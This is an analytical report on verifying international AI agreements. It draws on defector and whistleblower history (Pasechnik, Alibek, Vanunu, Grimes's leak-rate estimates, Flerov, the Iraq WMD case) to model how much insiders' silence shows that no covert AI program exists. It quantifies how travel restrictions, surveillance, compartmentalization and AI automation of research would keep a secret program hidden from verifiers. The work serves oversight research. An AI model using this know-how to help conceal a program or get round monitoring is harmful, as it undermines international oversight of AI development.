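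Pasechnik went in October with a colleague. When a message from Alibek's office called the institute directors to a meeting near Moscow, Pasechnik used it as a reason to book himself an earlier flight and suggested that the colleague stay an extra day as planned. Pasechnik went to Britain instead of returning home, and the colleague flew back on Saturday to find Pasechnik's wife waiting at the airport.

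Several controls failed to prevent Pasechnik's defection. Prior approval depended on a manager who saw no reason to refuse a senior scientist a business trip. Pasechnik could easily get away from his traveling companion, and he defected even though his wife stayed behind. Alibek had noticed on an earlier visit that Pasechnik seemed depressed about his career, but told nobody.

When Alibek reported the news, the head of Biopreparat immediately asked who had approved the trip and denied having heard about it in advance. A minister warned Alibek that he would take the blame if Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted someone punished. Gorbachev did not, but every manager who heard the story learned that approving a trip could put him at risk of punishment.

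It is harder to say how long the travel rules held Pasechnik back. An online biography, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, reports that he began planning to defect in 1988 but had never been allowed to go abroad. If so, the rules delayed him by about a year. According to Alibek, Pasechnik waited another six months after getting permission, perhaps out of fear or because of his family.

### What Pasechnik revealed, and who believed him

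British officials hid Pasechnik in an old house on the coast and questioned him for months. One of them, Christopher Davis of the Defence Intelligence Staff, recalled in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that British intelligence already had "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet program but little detail about the weapons. Pasechnik described a national network that the Soviet Union had disguised as civilian biotechnology. He also made it clear that some of the weapons were strategic, meaning they could decide a war by killing large numbers of people in enemy cities. The program was about ten times larger than Western analysts had suspected.

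Davis and his colleagues had concluded by the mid-to-late 1980s that the program existed, but many academics dismissed the idea, and politicians wanted to be very sure before accusing a superpower of cheating. Pasechnik was a witness the analysts could question again whenever someone raised an objection, and the case then moved quickly. Britain told the United States early on, and the Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* credits his account with prompting President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to act.

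The two countries' ambassadors protested in Moscow on May 14, 1990, according to Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Alibek dates the protest to late 1989 and Davis to April 1990, but Hoffman's date has the best evidence, because a Soviet deputy foreign minister took detailed notes at the meeting and a Politburo member wrote to Gorbachev about it the next day.

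The protest did not stop the program. In August 1990, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to a meeting with his American counterpart with a written statement that "We have no biological weapons." Biopreparat's managers decided to destroy everything connected with secret work at Pasechnik's institute. They had been preparing for inspectors since 1988, when they issued a manual of likely questions and answers for staff to memorize. Davis and other British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. They found spotless laboratories and heard absurd explanations, including that workmen had dented the door of a steel test chamber with a hammer while fitting it. They left more suspicious than they had arrived, but without a confession. According to Alibek, weapons research continued for two years after Pasechnik left.

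The public heard nothing about Pasechnik during this time. A former American official later told Alibek that the two governments had kept quiet because they feared an open quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms control talks. The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993). An analyst using only public sources would therefore have counted two more years of silence after an insider had told two governments almost everything he knew.

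### What Alibek added, and why he went home first

Pasechnik had run a research institute and knew little directly about weapons production, whereas Alibek had supervised the whole agency. After leaving for the United States in 1992, Alibek could describe how the laboratories, factories and military planners fitted together and how officials had organized the deception. The New York Times obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) treats Alibek's account as confirmation of Pasechnik's.

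Confirmation from a second insider was valuable, though the two had worked in the same organization and Alibek had a financial interest, since the Americans had offered him paid work as a consultant on biological defense. One of Alibek's more alarming claims was that Soviet scientists had worked on combining smallpox with other viruses. Asked about this claim, Davis placed it "probably at the edge" of what the program was doing. Alibek is most reliable on matters that other evidence supports, such as the agency's purpose and size.

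Alibek's departure shows how officials relied on restricting relatives' travel to deter defection. By 1992 he had resigned and was representing a Kazakh bank, and he could travel abroad alone. A friend in the KGB, the Soviet security service, told him that some people were nervous about him. The friend said he had reassured them that Alibek would never live abroad without his family and that "he would never get permission to leave with them."

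In September 1992 Alibek was in New York on business. Through an intermediary, American officials urged him to stay and let them bring his family out later, warning that if he went back he might never be able to leave again. Although he had a safe place, protection and people eager to question him, he flew back to Moscow. He and his wife told their two sons that they were going on holiday to Kazakhstan. The day before they left, a KGB officer phoned to ask for a meeting, and Alibek said he would be back in about two weeks. From Kazakhstan, by then an independent country, the family reached the United States by a route he has kept secret.

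Holding Alibek's relatives delayed him by only a few weeks, but it forced him to go back to a city where the police were recording when he came and went. A year or two earlier, before Kazakhstan became independent and while the KGB was stronger, the same journey might have failed. Pasechnik faced a similar choice and did not go back, so this control clearly affects some people more than others.

### Exit visas and the émigrés who got out

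The Soviet Union also applied secrecy rules to people who wanted to emigrate openly. Citizens needed an exit visa, which officials could refuse to anyone who had once had access to state secrets. Most of the well-documented cases concern Soviet Jews. About 51,000 left in 1979, when the government was relatively permissive, and fewer than 1,000 in 1986. By the mid-1980s Western campaigners counted about 11,000 "refuseniks," Jews who had been denied exit visas. That total includes people refused for other reasons, so it is only an upper limit on the number of secrecy refusals among those counted.

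Some applicants waited about 17 years to leave, including Vladimir Slepak, an engineer who had worked on radar (1970 to 1987), and Alexander Lerner, a specialist in automatic control (1971 to 1988). Many applicants also lost their jobs and could then be prosecuted for not working. An insider who merely asked to leave would therefore lose access to current secrets and draw the attention of the police. In 1991, a Soviet law finally limited secrecy refusals to five years in most cases. Russia's 1996 law kept this limit but allowed an extension to ten years.

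Western and Israeli officials questioned many émigrés, but the visa system had already screened out those who knew most. The émigrés could describe factories, shortages, scientific institutes and rumors. Several émigré scientists spoke to the Wall Street Journal, which claimed in a 1984 series that Soviet laboratories were using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. Critics thought the evidence was weak because the witnesses had mostly worked near the program rather than inside it. Alibek and Handelman later confirmed that the Soviet Union had been doing such work since the 1970s.

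A verifier should therefore ask what kinds of people are emigrating as well as how many, since ten thousand engineers could leave a country without any of them having been inside the relevant facility.

### Why Biopreparat's secret lasted

Travel limits, compartmentalization and Western disbelief could each explain why fifteen years passed without a decisive account from an insider.

Disbelief explains part of the delay, because governments could have taken the émigrés' reports and Shevchenko's memoir more seriously. Even Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to end the American program, found the tainted-meat story about Sverdlovsk plausible until his own research team disproved it in the early 1990s. But Davis and his colleagues, who did not share this disbelief, still lacked the detail they needed to convince anyone else. If disbelief had been the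 main obstacle, we would expect to find a convincing witness whom governments had ignored, and none has come to light.

Compartmentalization hid the program from many Soviet officials, though less well than its designers hoped. Alibek believed that Shevardnadze had never been briefed, but documents Hoffman obtained show that Shevardnadze helped manage the concealment in 1990. Other diplomats guessed the truth. One told Alibek's colleagues to stop lying to him, and another signed a denial after remarking that he knew none of it was true. Compartmentalization and travel limits reinforced each other, because few people both had evidence and could go abroad. The diplomats who guessed could travel but had only suspicions to report, and most of the scientists with evidence stayed at home.

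Pasechnik's case shows that compartmentalization alone would have achieved little. His former colleagues were reassured that there was much he did not know about production, but he knew Biopreparat's purpose, which Britain and the United States most needed to learn.

The best reason to think the travel limits prevented defections is that hundreds of Soviet intelligence and security officers defected over the years, many of them while working abroad, even though they had passed strict screening and their colleagues watched them closely. Biopreparat's scientists rarely went abroad, and none defected before 1989. At least three then left within three years: Pasechnik, Alibek and Sergei Popov, a biologist who went to the West in 1992.

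In the years when travel changed, the Soviet Union also fell apart, salaries shrank, and many scientists lost faith in the state they had served. Pasechnik left before the worst of this, which slightly favors the travel explanation. Travel limits probably did the most to keep a well-informed witness from appearing, while disbelief led people to give the lesser evidence too little weight.

### Vanunu and Dimona

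Mordechai Vanunu began working at Israel's nuclear research center near Dimona in 1976. He was a technician in Machon 2, an underground factory that only about 150 of the center's roughly 2,700 staff could enter. He had signed a secrecy agreement and promised not to visit Arab or communist countries for five years after leaving the job. Otherwise he traveled much as other Israelis did. Hall (2026), in *40 years later*, writes that in the early 1980s he toured Europe and, against his employer's rules, North America.

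Security officers had plenty of warning. Vanunu opposed the 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for the rights of Arab citizens, and the officers questioned him three times in 1984, once after a trip to France. He lost his job in a round of layoffs in early 1985, but his union got it back. He then secretly shot two rolls of film of the factory. He left with a grievance, but the sources disagree on whether he was laid off or resigned. The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) reported that the center had made him redundant with 180 others, whereas the Israeli Supreme Court's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004) found that his name was on a layoff list but that he resigned on his own initiative in late 1985.

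In January 1986 Vanunu took a boat to Greece. He then flew to Thailand by way of Moscow, which broke his promise about communist countries, and settled in Sydney. Nobody stopped him, although a 1948 Israeli regulation lets the interior minister bar anyone from leaving if the departure might endanger state security. Dimona's staff could leave the country because officials chose not to use that power, even against a man they had repeatedly questioned.

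A journalist whom Vanunu met in Australia put him in touch with The Sunday Times, which brought him to London in September 1986. Its reporters questioned him for four weeks in all. They had Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist, interview him to look for scientific mistakes. They also sent his photographs and testimony to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer. The experts used the plutonium production rates Vanunu described to calculate that Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimates. Taylor called the program "considerably more advanced than indicated by any previous report."

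About ten years before Vanunu's disclosures, 62% of Israelis in a poll already believed that their country had the bomb, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986). Vanunu revealed the scale of the program, and as a named witness he gave evidence that other experts could test. He also explained how Israel had fooled satellites and earlier inspectors by burying the factory under a plain, little-used building.

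The Sunday Times took time to check Vanunu's story, and the delay put him in danger. Before publishing, the paper asked the Israeli embassy for comment, and the embassy confirmed that he had worked at Dimona. An agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist and persuaded him to join her in Rome. On September 30 Mossad agents drugged him there and put him on a ship to Israel. The paper published his story on October 5, while he was at sea. Going abroad had given Vanunu a safe place to talk and weeks of expert questioning, but he had only a newspaper to protect him, whereas Pasechnik had a government to hide him and lived in England until his death in 2001.

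An Israeli court sentenced Vanunu to 18 years in prison, and he spent 11 of them in solitary confinement. He has lived under travel restrictions since his release in April 2004, although restrictions of this kind did not stop him in 1986. The original orders barred him from leaving Israel, entering foreign embassies, having contact with foreigners, or going within 500 meters of an airport or border crossing without permission. He went back to prison in 2010 for meeting foreigners.

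The Supreme Court upheld the exit ban in 2004 because once Vanunu left the country, "the State would not be able to control his activities." In letters from prison, he had written that he hoped to testify at "the International Agency in Vienna," presumably the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Guards had also found notebooks in his cell in which he had redrawn parts of the factory from memory and translated his notes into English. Experts told the judges in a closed session that the notebooks contained secrets he had never published. Barnaby disagreed, saying the 1986 questioning had brought out everything Vanunu knew.

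In December 2019 the court again refused to let Vanunu leave Israel, The Jewish Press (2019) reported. His lawyer had long argued that information some 30 years old could not still be secret, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu*. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the restrictions protect real secrets or mainly warn other staff. Vanunu last announced a renewal in July 2024, and Hall reported in September 2026 that he still could not leave.

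### Comparing a closed border with an open one

Dimona suggests that travel restrictions alone don't explain Biopreparat's silence. According to The Sunday Times, Machon 2 had made warheads for 20 years before Vanunu spoke, and its staff could take holidays abroad. Loyalty, fear of prison and the small number of people involved kept Dimona's details secret for longer than Soviet travel restrictions kept Biopreparat's.

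Adjusting for staff size changes the comparison. If Dimona had 2,700 staff throughout those 20 years, it had one public informant in 54,000 years of work. Biopreparat's staff grew over time, but suppose it averaged 15,000 over the first 15 years. It then had no defectors in 225,000 years of work, when Dimona's rate would have produced about four. The difference is consistent with travel restrictions working, but the Dimona rate depends on one man, Vanunu, who is in the comparison only because he talked.

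### Programs missing from the record

Historians know most about secret programs that somebody eventually exposed. If a program's controls kept every insider from reaching an outsider, and no government ever admitted the program existed, it appears in no list of cases. The known cases therefore make insiders look more likely to expose a program than they are. They probably also make strict travel restrictions look less effective than they are, because the programs where those restrictions worked best are the most likely to be missing.

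Programs that came to light in some other way provide a partial correction. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and announced this itself in March 1993, before any insider had told the public. If the government had destroyed its records and said nothing, analysts might still be debating whether the bombs existed, and nobody could have known how long the staff had kept the secret.

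Informants whom foreign agencies never revealed are also missing, as they are from the statistics on American spies. A verifier without access to secret intelligence will sometimes think no insider has talked when another government is keeping an insider's disclosures secret, as Britain and the United States did with Pasechnik's.

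## Calculating how much the silence of insiders is worth

If no insider has come forward, there may be no program, or its staff may have stayed quiet, been unable to reach a verifier, or talked to someone else. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, human sources "can add confidence" that no secret AI development is taking place. A short formula can estimate how much confidence their silence adds, based on how likely the verifier would have been to receive a report if a program existed.

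### From one insider to a whole program

Let h be the chance per year that one insider produces a report that a verifier believes. Three things have to happen first, so h is a product:

h = w × a × c

Here w is the chance per year that the insider becomes willing to report, a is the chance that a willing insider reaches a verifier, and c is the chance that the verifier understands and believes the report.

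Let N be the number of people who know enough to make a useful report, and let h be the average number of believed reports each of them makes a year. N includes a cleaner who has seen rows of servers in a supposed warehouse, but it may not include a researcher who improves an algorithm without knowing where it will run. On average, the N people together make N × h believed reports a year, or N × h × t over t years.

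An average of 0.6 reports in two years does not mean a 60% chance of hearing something, because a program that produces two or three reports raises the average without making silence any less likely elsewhere. To find the chance of hearing nothing, divide the two years into 730 days. The chance that a given day passes without a report is 1 − 0.6/730. Raised to the power of 730, that gives about 55%. With ever shorter intervals the result approaches exp(−0.6), so the chance P of at least one report is

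P = 1 − exp(−N × h × t)

N and w correspond to what Baker and colleagues call the number and loyalty of accomplices, while a and c cover what happens after an insider has decided to talk. Each personnel control acts mainly on one input, and so does compartmentalization:

| Measure | Main effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances and loyalty screening | Lower w, mostly by removing people who would sell secrets | Lower N, if managers admit fewer people because each needs a check |
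| Surveillance | Lower w, through fear | Lower a, if security staff catch a willing insider in time; lower c, if insiders dare not take documents |
| Travel restrictions | Lower a | Lower c, because a verifier has less time to ask questions |
| Compartmentalization | Lower N | Lower c, because each insider can describe only a fragment |

### A worked example

All the inputs below are invented to illustrate the method. They describe the same program over two years, with and without strict controls. The verifier starts by assuming a 20% chance that the program exists.

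| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| People who know enough (N) | 300 | 100 |
| Willing to report, per year (w) | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reach a verifier (a) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Understood and believed (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Believed reports per insider per year (h) | 0.001 | 0.000125 |
| Expected reports in two years (N × h × t) | 0.6 | 0.025 |
| Chance of at least one report (P) | 45% | 2.5% |
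| Likelihood ratio of silence (1 − P) | 0.55 | 0.975 |
| Chance the program exists, after two years of silence | 12% | 19.6% |

Without controls, three of the 300 insiders become willing to report each year. One in five of them gets through, and the verifier believes half of those, so a believed report arrives about once every three years. With controls, it arrives about once every 80 years.

The last two rows update the odds in the same way as for any other evidence. Ignoring false reports for now, silence is certain if there is no program and has probability 1 − P if there is one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − P. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) by this ratio gives about 0.137 without controls, a probability of 12%, but barely changes the odds with controls.

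In this example, controls cut the expected number of reports by a factor of 24. A verifier would need 48 years of silence to learn as much as it could from two years of silence without controls, and few questions about an AI program will still matter after that long.

The starting figure of 20% has no firmer basis than the other figures. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls its modeling of covert AI projects a best guess and reports that its team members had different intuitions. A verifier who starts at 50% would end at 35% after silence without controls and 49% after silence with them. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the starting figure, so two analysts who start from different figures for a country can still agree on how much its insiders' silence should shift the odds.

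### How many people know enough

Developers' papers give a starting point for N. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits about 280 people. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists more than 500, and Google's first Gemini paper (2023) lists more than 900. The 300 insiders in the example are close to the GPT-4 count, the lowest of the three.

Such lists can overstate N because they include people who prepared a public release, which a secret program does not have, and many others whom compartmentalization would keep from learning what the work was for. They can also understate N because they leave out most of the construction crews, chip suppliers and officials. The lists are also dated, since all three papers describe models that companies built by mid-2024, when AI systems did much less of the work.

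The worldwide supply of researchers sets an upper limit on N. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development at thousands or tens of thousands. He also guesses that an international agreement making such research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. Researchers who then joined a secret project would have accepted breaking the rules, which should make them less willing than average to report it. But recruiters would presumably have to approach others who refused. Someone who turned down a suspicious job offer also belongs in N, because that person knows something useful, has no colleagues watching and still has a passport.

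### When AI does more of the research

Scher wrote in 2026 that AI companies were trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers but still needed people. He expects the work to shift substantially from people to AI within several years, and thinks AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers because they are easy to copy.

Suppose that 250 of the example's 300 insiders are researchers and engineers, and the other 50 are builders, suppliers, maintenance staff and officials. If AI replaces nine in ten of the researchers and engineers, N falls to 75 and P falls from 45% to 14%, even without any personnel controls. If AI replaces all 250, P is still nearly 10%, because people are still needed to build and maintain the data center.

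Automation could also shorten t. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, considers a company whose AI systems automate AI research and become extremely powerful within a few months. With 75 insiders and a six-month program, P is under 4%, and silence lowers the verifier's estimate only from 20% to 19.4%. Automation would then hide the program almost as well as the full set of controls in the worked example.

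Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a similar concern about the military, where AI might develop autonomous weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow." A government with such a system would have less reason to impose strict personnel controls, so the absence of those controls would offer little reassurance.

However, the forum post lists the objection that employees are more likely to leak or blow the whistle as the development becomes more momentous. To offset a fall in N from 300 to 75, w would have to rise fourfold, from 1% to 4% a year. That seems possible among researchers who think they are building something dangerous, but it is less likely among the electricians and cooling engineers who would make up most of the remaining insiders and may not know what the machines are doing. They could still tell a verifier where the building is, which may be enough if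 the agreement requires states to declare every large data center.

### How often insiders have exposed past secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure anything like h. Grimes wanted to show that conspiracy theories involving huge numbers of people, such as a faked moon landing, are implausible because someone would have talked. He estimated a leak rate from three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program; the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for the rate.

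| Secret | People counted | Years | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes counted leaks that exposed the secret, so his rate corresponds to h rather than w, though it also includes accidental leaks. The example's h is 0.001 without controls, about four times his highest rate, and 0.000125 with controls, which is within his range.

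At his lowest rate, a moon landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of exposure in less than four years. But about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure, and with 300 people the chance would take more than 2,400 years to reach 95%. By these figures, a small AI program looks easy to keep secret. Ross similarly points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

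Critics found problems with both the mathematics and the data. A reader posting as nmrqip noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some curves showed the chance of past exposure falling as conspirators died, as if "dead patients spring back into life." Grimes accepted this and published a *Correction* (2016). The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size, the ones that matter here.

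His formula is also peculiar in using the yearly chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where the simpler formula uses N × h. A chance cannot exceed 1, so under his formula even a secret known to everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The difference is modest for small groups. In the uncontrolled example, using his formula would lower P from 45% to 40%.

The data are a bigger weakness. In the thread that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins told the journal's handling editor that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times higher than in the other two. The editor answered that three estimates were better than none, which is fair as long as nobody treats them as precise.

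Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) makes the fullest case against the estimate. Grimes counted everyone in each institution, although most NSA employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. He did this deliberately to get the lowest reasonable leak rate, but a verifier needs the rate among people who knew. If 300 people knew about PRISM rather than 30,000, the rate is about 0.0004, a hundred times Grimes's estimate. If about 120 knew, the rate matches the example's 0.001.

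Israel's nuclear program shows the same sensitivity. Vanunu was one public informant in about 54,000 person-years of work by Dimona's entire staff, a rate of about 0.00002 per person-year. But only about 150 people could enter the underground factory, and counting only their roughly 3,000 person-years over 20 years raises the rate to about 0.0003. At that rate, with 300 insiders, P over two years is 18%, and silence lowers a 20% estimate to 17%. That is probably a better guide to a program without travel restrictions than the 12% in the worked example, though it rests on one case.

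Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress looked into it, but little happened. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also revealed relevant information without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee experiment before the press took it up in 1972, and a group wrote to the New York Times and the Washington Post about it without success.

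These people were willing to talk and reached someone, but c was close to zero. A treaty inspectorate should do better than a newspaper editor, since checking such reports would be its job, but the example's c of 0.5 is still generous for an insider who arrives without documents.

### Why AI insiders might be more willing

None of the programs above had an official body outside the country waiting for reports from its staff. An AI agreement with a whistleblower office would provide one, which might raise w. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which draws a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, finds that at least 87% reported for apparently moral reasons, though often with other motives too. If that holds for AI, clearances are worst at removing the people most likely to report.

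The cases are less encouraging about a. Whistleblowers usually moved toward more independent, outside bodies over time, and only 13% reported anonymously. An engineer who follows that pattern in a secret program will complain to a manager first and under their own name. In an ordinary company this takes time and may end the engineer's career, but in a program that controls passports and reads messages, it warns the security office before any verifier hears the complaint. Retaliation is also a risk, since four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, three of them employees of private companies.

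The sample contains people who became well known, so it can't be used to estimate how many employees saw similar wrongdoing and stayed silent. It can inform a guess about who reports and why, but w is still a guess.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats insiders as independent, but they share managers, pay and political views, so if one is unhappy, others probably are too. Suppose the verifier thinks a program is equally likely to have good morale, with h at 0.0001, or bad morale, with h at 0.0019. The average is still 0.001, but P over two years falls from 45% to 37%. Bad morale may produce several reports where one would have been enough, and the extra reports do not make up for the lower chance of getting any report when morale is good. Any uncertainty about h lowers P in this way, so a verifier who enters only a best guess will overrate the value of silence.

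Rates also change over time. Biopreparat had no defectors for fifteen years and then at least three in three years. An AI program might be just as uneven, with few people willing to talk until they learn that their government has signed an agreement it is breaking. The size of the program changes too. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, accounts for growth in the number of people involved. In his model, a pandemic hoax by public health agencies alone would reach an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks. If it also included the growing number of researchers who published on the virus, it would take only 50 weeks.

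To allow for such changes, a verifier can calculate N × h separately for each year and add the results. If h is 0.001 and a program has 300 insiders in its first year and 100 in its second, the expected number of reports is 0.4. Using the first year's headcount for both years would give 0.6. Silence from years when hardly anyone knew, or when nobody had a reason to object, should count for very little.

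False reports have little effect on how much silence is worth as evidence. If liars and mistaken witnesses are equally common whether or not the program exists, they make silence less likely by the same factor in both cases, so the likelihood ratio does not change. False reports matter a great deal when someone does speak. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on the account of a defector known as Curveball, who had described to German intelligence mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist.

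Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance of believing a false report over two years. Without controls, believing at least one report raises the verifier's estimate from 20% to about 71%. With controls, the estimate rises only to 27%, because a real insider is so unlikely to get through that the report is probably false. Strict controls therefore weaken the evidence from reports as well as from silence. The verifier can recover much of the lost value by demanding proof that is hard to fake, such as a location that inspectors can check, but a stricter standard also lowers c for honest insiders.

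The remaining problem is that all the historical rates come from secrets that came out. Suppose ten programs each had 1,000 insiders for five years, and three of them leaked once. The true rate is three leaks in 50,000 person-years, or 0.00006. A historian who knew of only the three exposed programs would calculate three in 15,000, or 0.0002, more than three times the true rate. Grimes conceded that this bias might exist but thought his cautious headcounts more than made up for it. Hagen replies that nobody can know whether they did, because nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed hidden.

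Insiders who were never caught bias the historical rate in the opposite direction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, points out that organizations tend to underestimate insider activity because the most capable insiders may never be found out. The rate may therefore be too high for a verifier who waits for public whistleblowers and too low for a government with good spies.

### Which control matters most

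Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes. Every row below starts from the example without controls and covers two years.

| Change | Chance of at least one report | Chance the program exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45% | 12.1% |
| Willingness (w) halved, to 0.005 | 26% | 15.6% |
| Credibility (c) halved, to 0.25 | 26% | 15.6% |
| Insiders (N) cut to a third, to 100 | 18% | 17.0% |
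| Access (a) cut to a quarter, to 0.05 | 14% | 17.7% |
| N, w and a all cut, as in the example with controls | 2.5% | 19.6% |

Reducing access has the largest effect only because the example cuts it by the largest factor. The inputs multiply, so halving any of them has the same effect. Each input's importance in practice depends on how far a real program can reduce it.

Screening probably has the smallest effect, since it removes few people and tends to miss those who object on moral grounds. Fear of surveillance could reduce w severalfold. Travel restrictions and surveillance together might reduce a almost to zero for senior researchers, while barely changing it for a truck driver who delivers transformers. The number of insiders, N, varies most, from perhaps a few dozen in a highly automated program to thousands in one that has to build a new data center. A verifier with time to investigate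 only one input should therefore estimate N first, and then ask how many of those people the controls cover.

The answer can change the result considerably. Suppose that in the example with controls, 50 construction and maintenance workers also know enough, and no controls apply to them. At the uncontrolled h of 0.001, they add 0.1 expected reports over two years, four times as many as the 100 controlled insiders. P rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and silence now lowers the verifier's estimate to 18.1%.

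A verifier can also work out which input it would gain most from restoring. If the 100 controlled insiders had the same access to a verifier as before, perhaps through protected visits, P would rise from 2.5% to 9.5%. Either restoring their willingness or believing every one of them would raise it only to 4.9%. But the verifier can improve c on its own, by employing people who understand AI data centers and can question a frightened witness well.

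Even weak evidence from insiders can be useful alongside a search for hardware. Suppose a search using satellites and power records had a 50% chance of finding the program if it existed, and found nothing. That halves the odds that the program exists, lowering the estimate from 20% to 11%. Silence from insiders would lower it further, to 6%, if there were no personnel controls, but would leave it at 11% if there were. The two results may not be independent, though, because a state that hides its buildings well probably controls its staff well too. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that public information gives little idea of what intelligence agencies can detect by combining all their methods, so the 50% is hard to estimate.

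## Deciding whether the controls themselves reveal a sensitive program

Strict controls make insiders' silence weaker evidence that no sensitive program exists, but outsiders may notice the controls themselves. In 1942 a Soviet physicist worked out from scientific journals that the United States was hiding nuclear research.

### The missing fission papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without anything striking them. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year, the military trained him as an engineer for bombers, but he kept arguing that nuclear research should resume. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov took this to mean the Americans had a secret project,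 and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

Flerov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on uranium so that Germany could not use them. An innocent explanation for the gap in publications was possible but unlikely. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of its physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. But physicists had published about 100 papers on fission within a year of its discovery, and Flerov's own calculations suggested that it could power a bomb. He knew the subject well enough to judge that a country at war would not simply drop it.

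His letter may have had little effect. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Moscow also already had better evidence. In October 1941 a spy had supplied a British report that a bomb was feasible, according to National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project only on September 28, 1942, after receiving more intelligence about German work. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West was working on a bomb.

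Beria could have used the journals to resolve his doubt. Britain might have planted a document, but faking the gap in the journals would have required persuading a whole field of American physicists to stop publishing.

Censors can also draw attention to a fact by deleting it. In 1945 the United States published an official history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report. A later edition left out a sentence saying that fission products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Soviet translation followed the later edition but restored the sentence, so someone in Moscow had compared the two editions and noticed what the Americans wanted to hide.

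Arnold Kramish, the American analyst who spotted this, later used the same method against the Soviet Union. Time's *Science* reports that Kramish and Melville Ruggles, both at RAND, pieced together the early Soviet atomic program mostly from Russian periodicals that had lain almost untouched in the Library of Congress.

### Guards and trucks in Iraq

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the United Nations Security Council satellite photographs of an ammunition depot at Taji in Iraq and said that four of its 15 bunkers held chemical weapons. He cited as "sure signs" a security post with special guards and a truck that he identified as a decontamination vehicle. In a second photograph, taken as UN inspectors arrived, the trucks were gone. Powell took this to mean that Iraq had cleaned up the site.

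Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, replied nine days later that the two photographs were several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine. Another inspector, Jørn Siljeholm, told the Associated Press that the supposed decontamination vehicles his teams inspected always turned out to be water trucks or fire engines. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found only a small number of old munitions and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

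Analysts had some reason for their reading, because they associated similar trucks and guards with Iraqi depots that had held chemical weapons around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. That gave them half of the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the signs if the weapons were there. They had much less idea of the other half, and any large ammunition depot is likely to have guards and a fire engine. If 90% of chemical depots and 75% of ordinary ones had both, the ratio would be only 1.2. (These percentages are invented.)

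Powell also counted the trucks as evidence of chemical weapons both when they were there and when they were gone. If seeing a truck raises the probability of chemical weapons, then seeing no truck must lower it, unless the analyst has separate evidence that someone moved the truck to deceive the inspectors.

In 2005, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found that analysts had concluded activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing without accounting for the fact that satellites were photographing those sites more often. Reports of travel controls at Chinese AI companies raise the same problem, because journalists had more reason to look for such controls once DeepSeek became famous.

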